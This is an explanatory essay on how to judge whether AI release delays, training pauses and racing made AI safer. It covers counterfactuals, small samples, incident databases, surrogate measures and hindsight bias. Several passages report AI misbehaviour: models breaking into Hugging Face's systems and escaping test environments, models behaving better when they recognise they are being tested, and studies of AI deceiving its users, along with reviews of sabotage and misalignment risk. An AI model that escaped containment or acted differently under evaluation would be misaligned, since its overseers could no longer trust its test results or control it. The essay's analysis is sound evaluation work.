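# Judging after the fact whether an AI pacing decision improved safety

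## What does it mean to say that a pacing decision made AI safer?

A pacing decision is a choice about how fast to train, use or release an AI model, such as holding a model back or rushing it out. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), face these choices with every new model, and they often say afterwards that their choice made the world safer. That is a claim about cause and effect, so checking it requires some idea of what would have happened if the company had chosen differently, which philosophers and statisticians call the counterfactual.

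Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a claim of this kind in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Looking back over six years, he judged that the company's "track record validates the overall strategy" (Amodei, 2026). He calls this strategy a race to the top, in which a careful company at the front of the field leads its rivals to adopt better practices. The founders hoped this would make the total risk from AI lower than if Anthropic did not exist.

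Both statements compare the real world with one that nobody has seen. The founding hope compares it with a world without Anthropic, but the verdict on the track record doesn't specify an alternative. The choice matters because the same strategy might look good compared with a world without Anthropic and bad compared with one in which Anthropic had stayed slightly behind the leaders. Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field, so a slower Anthropic is a serious alternative.

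*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. As a track record, Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. Calvin had drawn up his own list of nine items, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which included deals for $500 billion of computing power and a new version of Anthropic's safety policy that dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Neither list can settle whether Anthropic's decisions made AI safer, and adding more items would not help. Giving up revenue is decent evidence that Anthropic meant what it said about safety, but the amount it gave up doesn't measure the effect on safety. Similarly, a company that buys more chips has sped up, but whether that makes the world more dangerous again depends on what would have happened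 otherwise.

### The kinds of pacing decision

Five kinds come up repeatedly.

- Staged release gives access to a model step by step, by model size, group of users or function. In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, as Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, recounts.
- Delayed release keeps a finished model from outside users for a time, or for good. OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release a model named Astra 6.1 after it fell short in internal safety tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026).
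- Paused training stops or postpones the computation that makes a model more capable. In August 2026 OpenAI halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, as described in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.
- Limited internal use restricts what the developer itself does with a finished model. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before it applies a new frontier model, meaning one among the most capable in existence, to research on making later models more capable, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported.
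- Racing means training or releasing sooner than one otherwise would because of what rivals are doing or may do. In December 2025 9to5Mac relayed a report by The Verge that OpenAI would bring out GPT-5.2 early to answer Google's Gemini 3.

The kinds of pacing decision overlap. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026, gave them to a small group of partners working on cyber defence, and opened them to everyone in June. This was a staged release, and for everyone outside the group it was also a delay of about four months.

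Racing is harder to identify than the other items on the list because its definition already contains a counterfactual ("sooner than one otherwise would"). OpenAI disputes the GPT-5.2 example. When the model came out, Fortune (2025) quoted Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, as saying that the company had been building it for many months and that Gemini 3 was not the reason for the date. Simo acknowledged that the company's emergency push after Gemini 3 had helped. Before asking whether racing did harm here, an evaluator has to establish that OpenAI raced at all, which requires knowing when it would have released the model if Google had launched nothing.

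### Two outcomes, one of them observed

Statisticians have a compact way of writing this down. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, building on work by Donald Rubin, starts from a unit (a patient, a classroom, a piece of equipment) that could receive either of two treatments. Each unit has two potential outcomes, one for each treatment, and the effect is the difference between them. For a pacing decision the treatments are delaying and not delaying. Let Y be some measure of harm, say the number of serious cyberattacks that people carry out with a model in the year after it is finished. The effect of the delay is then

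Y(delay) − Y(no delay).

If there would be 6 attacks with the delay and 10 without it, the effect of the delay is −4 attacks, and it makes AI safer by that measure. But the company either delays or does not, so we can only ever observe one of the two numbers. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

An effect is also always relative to a stated alternative, as Holland insists. The claim "the delay made AI safer" is incomplete until it specifies the alternative, such as releasing in February or releasing to nobody.

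Holland still allowed that causal knowledge is possible. People flick a light switch, see the lamp come on, and reasonably believe that it would have stayed dark if they had left the switch alone. They are assuming that the room behaves the same way from one minute to the next and that earlier flicking has not changed it. Scientists make the same two assumptions when they test the same laboratory equipment twice. Neither assumption holds well for AI releases. Attackers, defenders and rival models change between February and June, and if a company withdraws a model and releases it again, people will already have learned from the first release.

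The other way around the problem is to estimate an average effect instead of the effect in a single case. As in a drug trial, some units get the treatment, others do not, and the difference between the two groups' average outcomes is the estimate. This requires many units and care in choosing which ones get the treatment. Holland stresses that both approaches rest on assumptions nobody can test directly, so what matters in practice is how believable they are in a given case. For pacing decisions, four difficulties recur.

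### Few cases, and cases that touch each other

A handful of companies build frontier models, and they have made few well-documented pacing decisions since 2019. Those decisions differ in almost every way. For example, a text generator whose makers worried about fake news has little in common with a model that can break into computer networks. Some claims concern even fewer cases. Amodei compares the world with a world that has no Anthropic, and an average can't be calculated because there is only one world to observe.

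Treating each company as a unit provides more cases but introduces another problem, called interference, in which one developer's decision changes the results of the developers it is compared with. Listing just two outcomes for each unit assumes that its result depends only on its own treatment. That is reasonable for most pills, but not for vaccines, which also protect neighbours, or for AI developers, who routinely affect one another. If two developers can each delay or go ahead, each has four potential outcomes instead of two. With five developers, each has 32. The effect of a delay is then no longer a single number, because it depends on whether rivals match the delay or exploit it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have had this distinction in mind in September 2026, when he talked to staff about a voluntary pause that competing laboratories would join (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI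 seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

Interference also spoils comparisons that look natural. Two weeks after Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, Altman declared a "code red" that moved people and computing power to ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising (Fortune, 2025). An analyst who used OpenAI as the unaffected comparison when measuring the effect of Google's launch would be relying on a company whose plans the launch had just changed. The same problem affects any verdict on Anthropic's strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that a company racing at the frontier in order to set an example pushes its rivals to copy the racing as well as the example. If so, the strategy has two opposing effects on other companies, and an analyst can't see either by looking at Anthropic's own models.

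### Developers delay when they are worried

Drug trials assign treatment at random, but AI developers decide for themselves when to slow down, and they tend to do so when something has frightened them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes two warnings that preceded the company's August 2026 slowdown. In July, its models had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during what was meant to be an internal test. Early evidence also suggested that a coming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's safety policy labels "Critical".

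Even a delay that no incident prompted reflects a judgement about danger. Anthropic put off training its next model from November 2026 to January. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, but that the company wanted better alignment and security than it then had (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

This is selection, and it can turn a true effect upside down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the models which developers delay are the dangerous ones. Each would lead to 10 attacks if released at once and leads to 6 after a delay. The models they release on schedule are tamer and lead to 3 each. Someone who simply compares the groups finds 6 attacks for delayed models against 3 for the rest, and concludes that delay doubles the harm. The arithmetic comes apart like this:

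observed gap = effect of delay on the delayed models + gap that would have existed anyway

(6 − 3) = (6 − 10) + (10 − 3)

3 = −4 + 7

The delay prevented four attacks per model, but the comparison doesn't show this. Only the 6 and the 3 are observed; the 10 is a counterfactual, so judging the delay's effect depends on how well one can estimate it.

Selection effects can also make a delay look more effective than it was. A company may be readiest to pause when it has little to lose, for instance because a training run has gone badly. Some internet users suspected this of OpenAI's August pause, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article for the business news service Yicai. The article adds that outsiders can hardly tell a pause for safety from a cover story for a disappointing model. If a weak model then does little damage, the delay gets credit for a result that came from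 the model's weakness.

### Harms that are rare or late

The outcomes people most want to prevent are rare, so a year without one is very weak evidence about whether a pacing decision improved safety. Suppose that releasing a certain model immediately carries a 2% chance of catastrophe within a year, and that delaying it reduces the chance to 1%. Halving the risk would be a large improvement, but a year without catastrophe would be almost as likely without the delay (98%) as with it (99%). A study would need about 2,300 immediate releases and 2,300 comparable delayed ones to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. The leading companies combined have released far fewer frontier models than that.

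Other harms appear years later or have no clear cause. Solaiman points out that a deployed system's effects may be hard to trace back to it, and that waiting for long-term evidence is not feasible when systems are powerful and the risks are high. Judgements about pacing therefore rely on earlier measurements, and their accuracy depends largely on how closely those measurements track the harm that matters.

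### Change, benefit and wisdom

People who disagree about whether a pacing decision worked are often answering different questions. There are at least three such questions, and each needs different evidence.

One question is whether the decision changed anything, because a planned delay can have little effect in practice. In 2022 the company Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through its own servers before it released the weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run a model. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted version appeared, so the company had only those 12 days to learn or fix whatever it had meant to in the interval. The useful evidence is mostly about timing. It includes the release plan before the decision, the date on which rivals reached the same ability, any leaks, and whether circumstances would have forced the same choice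 anyway. Mowshowitz suspects that circumstances would have forced several of the decisions on Amodei's list.

When the dates are still in the future, people estimate them with models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues during the delay, though he thinks the model slightly understates this effect. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Both could be right, because Amodei is considering how much of its lead Anthropic gives up, while Lifland is estimating when dangerous capabilities arrive.

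The changes that a pacing decision causes can make AI less safe as well as safer. According to Solaiman, the time between the stages of a release is meant for watching for misuse and studying possible harms, so the safety benefit depends heavily on whether anyone did that work and whether it altered what came next. Keeping a model closed also has drawbacks, since fewer outsiders can examine it and more power stays with the company that built it. A delay might let a less careful rival take the lead. Early release can in principle improve safety by exposing flaws while models are still weak, but anyone who claims that it did also needs to compare the outcome with what would have happened if release had come later. Judging these effects requires measurements of harm and comparisons between people or systems that the decision affected and others that it did not.

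Saying that a pacing decision made AI safer can mean that it was wise, given what the people making it knew. The later outcome matters little to that judgment, and the useful evidence is what existed beforehand, such as test results, forecasts, internal objections and the available options. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that two employees e-mailed senior executives to warn about security months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments in 2026. Executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The e-mails count against the decision because executives had the warning beforehand, and they would count just as heavily if the models had never escaped.

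## Which outcomes could show that a delay helped?

To test whether a delay reduced harm, an evaluator has to choose an outcome to measure. Catastrophe worries people most, but counting catastrophes is almost useless because AI has not yet caused one. Other measures, such as recorded incidents and test scores, are available sooner or change more often, but they can change for reasons unrelated to the delay.

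### When nothing happens

Suppose developers have delayed ten models and no catastrophe has followed. If each decision carried the same risk p, and the results were independent, the chance of ten quiet outcomes would be (1 − p)^10. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

The incident-free record is therefore compatible with a risk of up to about 26% per decision. Lowering that upper bound to 1% would take 299 consecutive delays without an incident.

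That calculation concerns only the risk that remains after a delay. Measuring the delay's effect also requires a comparison group. The group size given earlier for telling a 2% risk from a 1% risk comes from a standard approximation:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The number is so large mainly because the formula divides by the square of a very small difference. If the event followed 20% of immediate releases and 10% of delayed ones, about 200 decisions per group would be enough.

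A small sample is still weak evidence under Bayesian reasoning, which updates a prior belief instead of testing for significance. Ten delays without an incident are only 1.11 times as likely if the risk per delay is 1% as if it is 2%. Someone who initially thought the two risks equally likely would end up about 53% confident in the lower one.

A quiet outcome is also ambiguous, because a successful precaution and a false alarm look the same afterwards. The year 2000 computer bug is the best-known example. Many programs stored years as two digits, so engineers feared they would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. The research firm Gartner estimated that repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide, and the US Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion. Some systems still failed, including about 10,000 card machines in British shops that stopped taking payments in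 the last days of 1999 and a US ground station that could not process spy-satellite images for several hours. A laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, and nobody noticed until May. But electricity, banking and air travel kept working, and people still argue about whether the repairs were the reason.

Critics such as the economist John Quiggin think much of the money was wasted. Italy and Russia had prepared far less than the United States or Britain and came through about as well, as did many small firms in rich countries that had done almost nothing. Defenders of the repairs reply that the less prepared countries relied less on computers and could fall back on manual work. They add that those countries also benefited from repairs made elsewhere, because Microsoft, IBM and other suppliers sent corrected software to customers everywhere,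 and late starters could skip checking equipment that others had already found harmless.

The small firms weaken the first reply, since they operated in highly computerised countries, but not the second, because they were using the same corrected software. This is another case of interference, so Italy's experience can't show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything, though it can still show that some of the later spending achieved little.

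A developer's record of finding and fixing a serious flaw during a delay is better evidence that the delay helped than a year without incidents afterward. Similarly, a bank that tested for the Y2K bug by setting its payment system's clock forward, and saw the system crash, had good reason to believe that its repair prevented a failure.

### Recorded incidents

Most counts of AI incidents come from three public databases. Editors compile the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor groups news stories into events. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined all three and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, about two-thirds of them from the OECD's monitor. It compared 1,901 of the incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator and found that the companies had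 reported fewer than 2% of them.

Most of the record therefore depends on what journalists notice. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems that deceive their users or developers, points out that news coverage favours events that are novel, emotional or deadly over technical ones. The record also tends to miss slow harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, gives growing dependence on a chatbot as an example of a harm that rarely produces a single event to report.

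The AI Incident Database also adds some incidents years after they happened. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, including one about a wrongful arrest in June 2021. At least 15 of the 148 involve Kosovo, because Atherton had decided to search that country's news for older cases. Someone who used the new entries to judge a decision made that spring would partly be measuring what Atherton chose to search for. Past totals change as well, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that its yearly figures may no longer match the database.

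Even a complete list of news reports would need careful interpretation. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that a raw count mixes together. Written as a product, they are

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that somebody records

A developer that delays a model to improve it is usually trying to reduce harm per use. Suppose it cuts harm per use by 20%, but publicity about the delay makes journalists more attentive and raises by half the share of harms that are recorded. If use stays the same, the number of recorded harms rises by 20% (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2) even though the model does less harm.

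Entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. When Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 2024 entries represented 2 harmful conversations and the 2025 entries between 10,014 and 110,025. Some of the 2025 entries described one person, while others summarised a wider problem, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating use and harm separately, and giving no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

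New laws will fill only part of the gap. The EU's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported to authorities, which have no mandate to publish the reports. California's law, and New York's from 2027, will cover only a handful of frontier developers and the most serious events. Neither requires public disclosure. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports.

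Public incident entries often lack the details needed to judge a pacing decision. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that they mostly contain high-level information, which is enough to spot trends but seldom enough to find causes. To evaluate a delay, an analyst would at least need to know which model was involved and whether the developer had fixed the flaw in the meantime. Near misses are more common than accidents, so reports of them would give analysts more data. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines reporting in nine other safety-critical industries and considers including near misses in a possible American system for AI.

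### Attacks and misuse

Developers can inspect activity on their own platforms, so they can see some misuse that never reaches the news. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports about hackers, fraudsters and propagandists whose accounts they have closed. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, points out that counts of such cases depend on how much each company invests in detection. The counts also include attempts that the company stopped before they did harm.

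In his October 2026 reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen and blocked potential attempts to use its models for bioweapons. A rise in blocked attempts after a delay wouldn't by itself show that the delay helped, because it could mean either that the company had used the time to build a better detector or that more people were trying.

Security firms and police also count attacks, and they have less stake in making a developer look good. But they often can't tell which model an attacker used, which matters because delaying one model only prevents attacks for which the attacker had no adequate substitute. Counts of repaired software are less direct evidence, because they measure defenders' work rather than attacks. Such counts came from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos.

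### Safeguards and alignment tests

Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to stop people from getting dangerous help from a model. Developers and outside testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, check safeguards by trying to get around them and recording how often the attempts succeed. They can do this before release, without waiting for anyone to come to harm.

This measure suits delayed releases well because both sides of the comparison may be observable. A developer can test the safeguards as they stood on the planned release date and again as they stood on the actual one. If testers get past them in 30% of attempts the first time and 10% four months later, the safeguards have improved. The delay may not have caused the improvement, though, because the developer might have made the same repairs while the model was in public use. In that case, the delay protected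 people only during the months before the developer would have made those repairs anyway.

Safeguards can also work less well in practice than they were designed to. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an 11-month gap in one of the classifiers, or automatic screening programs, that guard against chemical and biological misuse. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's report. Anyone who judged the safeguards by their design during those months would have overrated them.

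Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, including when it could cheat or deceive them. Developers run most of these tests too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known problems, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers actively search for bad behaviour. The fixed tests make it easy to compare a model before and after a delay, but a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its own assessment, and OpenAI found more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra. A higher score after extra training might therefore come from better behaviour or from better recognition of tests.

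Even a trustworthy score would leave out the people who use the model. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) use misinformation as an example in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. A test can show how often a model produces false statements, but whether anyone believes them depends on who is using the model and how the product labels its output. The effect on public debate also depends on factors such as fact-checking. They regard tests of the model alone as an early indicator of harm that needs to be combined with evidence about users and wider effects on society.

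### When a proxy can stand in for harm

Medicine has studied this problem for decades, because trials that wait for patients to die are slow and expensive. Researchers often use a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when this is legitimate. The treatment must affect the surrogate, the surrogate must predict the true outcome, and the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, this last condition is

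P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Once a doctor knows a patient's blood pressure, learning whether the patient took the drug should not change the doctor's estimate of the patient's stroke risk.

A surrogate can predict the outcome well and still fail this condition. Doctors in the 1980s knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1,498 patients whose extra beats they were known to suppress. Patients randomly received either a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs could also trigger fatal heart rhythms, an effect that the surrogate, extra heartbeats, did not capture.

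For a delayed AI model, Prentice's condition would require that, once we know how well the safeguards performed in tests, knowing whether the developer delayed the model would not improve our estimate of the harm that followed. A delay can easily violate this condition by improving the safeguards while giving a less careful rival time to attract the same users. The test score then rises, but total harm may rise too. The condition can also fail if the developer uses the delay to train the model on problems that resemble the test.

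Checking a surrogate requires data on the true outcome. Cardiologists could compare heartbeats with deaths in hundreds of patients. AI evaluators might eventually be able to compare safeguard tests with ordinary misuse, such as fraud, which happens often enough to count. They can't do this for catastrophes, so anyone who uses a test score to claim that a delay reduced catastrophic risk relies on an argument about how the score relates to that risk.

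### What rivals do

A delay can do harm if a rival responds by rushing ahead, but its main benefit may be that a rival matches the delay or adopts the same safety practice. Evaluators have to piece together what the rival did from release dates, company policies and news reports, and working out why the rival did it is harder.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more capable models, in September 2023. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The order fits Amodei's idea of a race to the top. But the British government had asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's rivals had another reason to write them. Copying a policy may also have little lasting effect, because companies can weaken their policies later, as Anthropic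 did when it dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop.

### Estimates of catastrophe

Estimates of the probability of catastrophe at least address the outcome that people care about most, but they often cover different risks. In September 2026 a leading Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). The month before, Anthropic had rated the catastrophic risk from misalignment in its own models as low. The two are compatible if the researcher meant AI in general, because the company's rating covers particular models as of July. To measure a delay's effect, an evaluator needs two estimates for the same period, one with the delay and one without it, and a risk rating supplies only one.

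METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's rating in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They had read the internal version and thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

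The reason for a low risk determines which decisions deserve credit for it. As a simplification with invented numbers, suppose that

risk = chance the model is capable of causing a catastrophe × chance it would try × chance the safeguards fail

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being capable enough to cause harm and a 50% chance of trying, and its safeguards would fail 40% of the time, so the risk is 0.2%. The developer delays release and halves the failure rate, which lowers the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, to 0.1%. An outside reviewer would call the risk low either way, mostly because the model probably isn't capable enough. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the same improvement in safeguards would reduce the risk from 10% to 5%. The first model's low rating therefore can't show that the delay made much difference, or that its safeguards will be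 adequate for the second model.

A pause in training could look better in the same review, because the pause might be why the model's capabilities were limited. To credit the pause, the developer would have to show that without it, the model would have become dangerous during the period in question.

In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report and agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 was low, citing experience with earlier models and the model's limited capabilities. When METR reviewed the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it also drew some of its confidence from the weeks the model had already been in public use without a major incident. Capabilities keep growing, which weakens the reassurance from limited capabilities, and a few weeks without a major incident are weak evidence about rare events or about a model that might behave differently when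 the stakes are higher.

Later reviews suggest the margin is shrinking. Anthropic's rating for misalignment risk rose from "very low" to "low" between its first two risk reports of 2026, although no catastrophe had occurred. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but considered it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Outsiders can check only some of the reasoning. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying its publication could help other developers speed up.

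### When to stop counting

The verdict on a delay can also depend on how long the evaluator waits before judging it. The invented numbers below are counts of serious attacks across all developers' models, starting when one company finishes a new model.

| Decision and what follows | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Release at once | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Delay, and a less careful rival takes the lead | 6 | 12 | 18 |
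| Delay, and defenders have to wait for a safer model | 12 | 2 | 14 |

When the rival takes the lead, the delay prevents four attacks in the first year, but over both years it causes two more attacks than it prevents. When defenders have to wait, the first year is worse because they lack a tool that would have helped them repair their systems. By the second year they have the tool, and it helps attackers less because the developer used the delay to strengthen its safeguards. Researchers who looked only at the first year would conclude that the delay helped in the first case and did harm in the second, but with two years of data they would conclude the opposite.

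The result also depends on when counting starts. Suppose a model leads to 10 attacks a year whenever it is available. A four-month delay leaves eight months of availability in the year after the model is finished, so the count for that year falls to about 7. The count for the first year after release is still 10. The first count is the right one if the aim was to give defenders four months to prepare, though it doesn't show whether the delay prevented the attacks or only postponed them. The second is better for judging whether the developer released a safer model.

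## Can a good decision be told from a lucky one?

Even a well-chosen measure of harm describes what happened after a decision, not how well the developer made it. One developer can test a model for months, release it for good reasons and still see somebody use it in a serious attack, while another can skip the tests and see no harm result. The quality of a decision depends on what the developer knew or could have found out beforehand, while the result also depends on luck.

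Outsiders can rarely see how a developer reached its decision, so they reason backwards from the result. Suppose a judge, meaning anyone who evaluates the decision, thinks a release equally likely to have been careful, with a 1% chance of disaster, or reckless, with a 20% chance. No disaster follows. Bayes' rule then gives

P(reckless | no disaster) = (0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.45

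The good result lowers the probability that the release was reckless only from 50% to about 45%, while a disaster would have raised it to about 95%. This is because a reckless release is 20 times as likely as a careful one to end in disaster, but four out of five reckless releases also end well, so a careful release is only 1.24 times as likely to end well.

The result matters here only because the judge can't see the preparations. If the judge had read the test reports and knew that the release was careful, a disaster would only be bad luck. Similarly, Baron and Hershey (1988) argue in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* that a result is fair evidence about a decision when the decision maker knew things the judge does not, but adds nothing once the judge knows them all. In experiments, people still judge decisions by their results even when they have all that information.

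### How knowing the result changes the verdict

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. For *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave Israeli students short accounts of unfamiliar events, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the chances of four possible endings without knowing which had occurred. Four other groups were each told that a different one of those endings had happened. Students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those told that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, students rated an ending as more likely when they were told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

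Asking people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff told new participants to answer as if they didn't know it, the gap was still 9.2 points. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to a line about British officers learning caution after early defeats than students who believed the Gurkhas had won.

Investigators who read a developer's old e-mails after an accident face the same difficulty, because they already know which warning came true. For example, two OpenAI employees e-mailed security warnings to executives. How heavily those warnings count against the executives depends on how many equally urgent warnings they received about other dangers, and on what became of those other warnings.

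Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study* (2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no reliable difference between judgements made with and without knowledge of the ending. Its pooled estimate of the effect was 0.12 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the successful replication. But Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler's *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (2022) reproduced the bias both between groups and in the same people before and after they learned the ending.

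Distorted memory may matter more for AI developers, who often describe years later what they expected at the time and can misreport it without lying. Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their predictions. Participants remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found a similar shift in memory, even though its participants rated the results as less foreseeable afterwards than before.

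Baron and Hershey looked for a different error, outcome bias, in which people rate a decision by its result even when they know the odds. They described a 55-year-old man with a heart condition whose physician chose a bypass operation that kills 8% of patients. Twenty students rated this and other medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The choice to operate scored 0.85 on average if the man lived and −0.05 if he died. Of the eight students asked whether results should count, seven said no, but they showed the bias too.

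*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Unlike the students in 1988, most participants said that results should count. Many people, then, seem to reject the distinction between a good decision and a good result rather than forget it. But the 44 who said that results should not count still gave higher ratings after success.

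People also judge a choice by how the alternative would have turned out. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man took a certain $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Similarly, a developer that holds a model back may look wiser when a rival's release goes badly. The rival's accident is some evidence about the risk, since nobody knows the true odds for a new model, whereas the gamble's odds were known. But the experiment suggests that people would give the cautious developer extra credit even if the accident provided no such evidence.

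Good results can lead people to trust a decision-maker more than the decisions justify. Baron and Hershey asked students whether they would let a classmate choose between two decks of cards for both of them, with a red card winning $20. After the classmate had won twice, 13 of 29 students became more willing and one became less willing. After two losses, 3 of 29 became more willing and 12 became less willing. In both cases, the classmate had started with a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary one. Switching makes sense after drawing a losing card but not after drawing a winning one, so the losing classmate had chosen better.

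### What reduces these biases

The best-supported remedy for hindsight bias is to explain how things could have turned out differently. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe a study in which physicians learned the correct diagnosis of a case. Those who had to give a reason for each competing diagnosis showed less bias, though they still showed some. But people who struggle to think of ten ways events could have gone differently may take the struggle as a sign that no other result was likely, so Roese and Vohs recommend stopping at two or three.

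Someone reviewing a delay that ended well could write down one way the model might have been harmless without the delay and one way the delay might have backfired. That should make the reviewer less certain, but it may not make the verdict more accurate. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* found only limited evidence that considering alternatives improves clinical reasoning.

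Expertise does not reliably protect against hindsight bias. An early analysis that pooled many studies found less of it among experts, but a later one with more studies and a stricter definition of expertise found no difference. Aiyer and colleagues cite research on outcome bias in which people relied less on results after the experimenters drew attention to what the decision makers had intended. Withholding the result would work better, but reviewers of a famous AI release already know how it turned out. If the developer had written down its reasons before the release, reviewers could at least check what it expected.

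### One accident against a safety record

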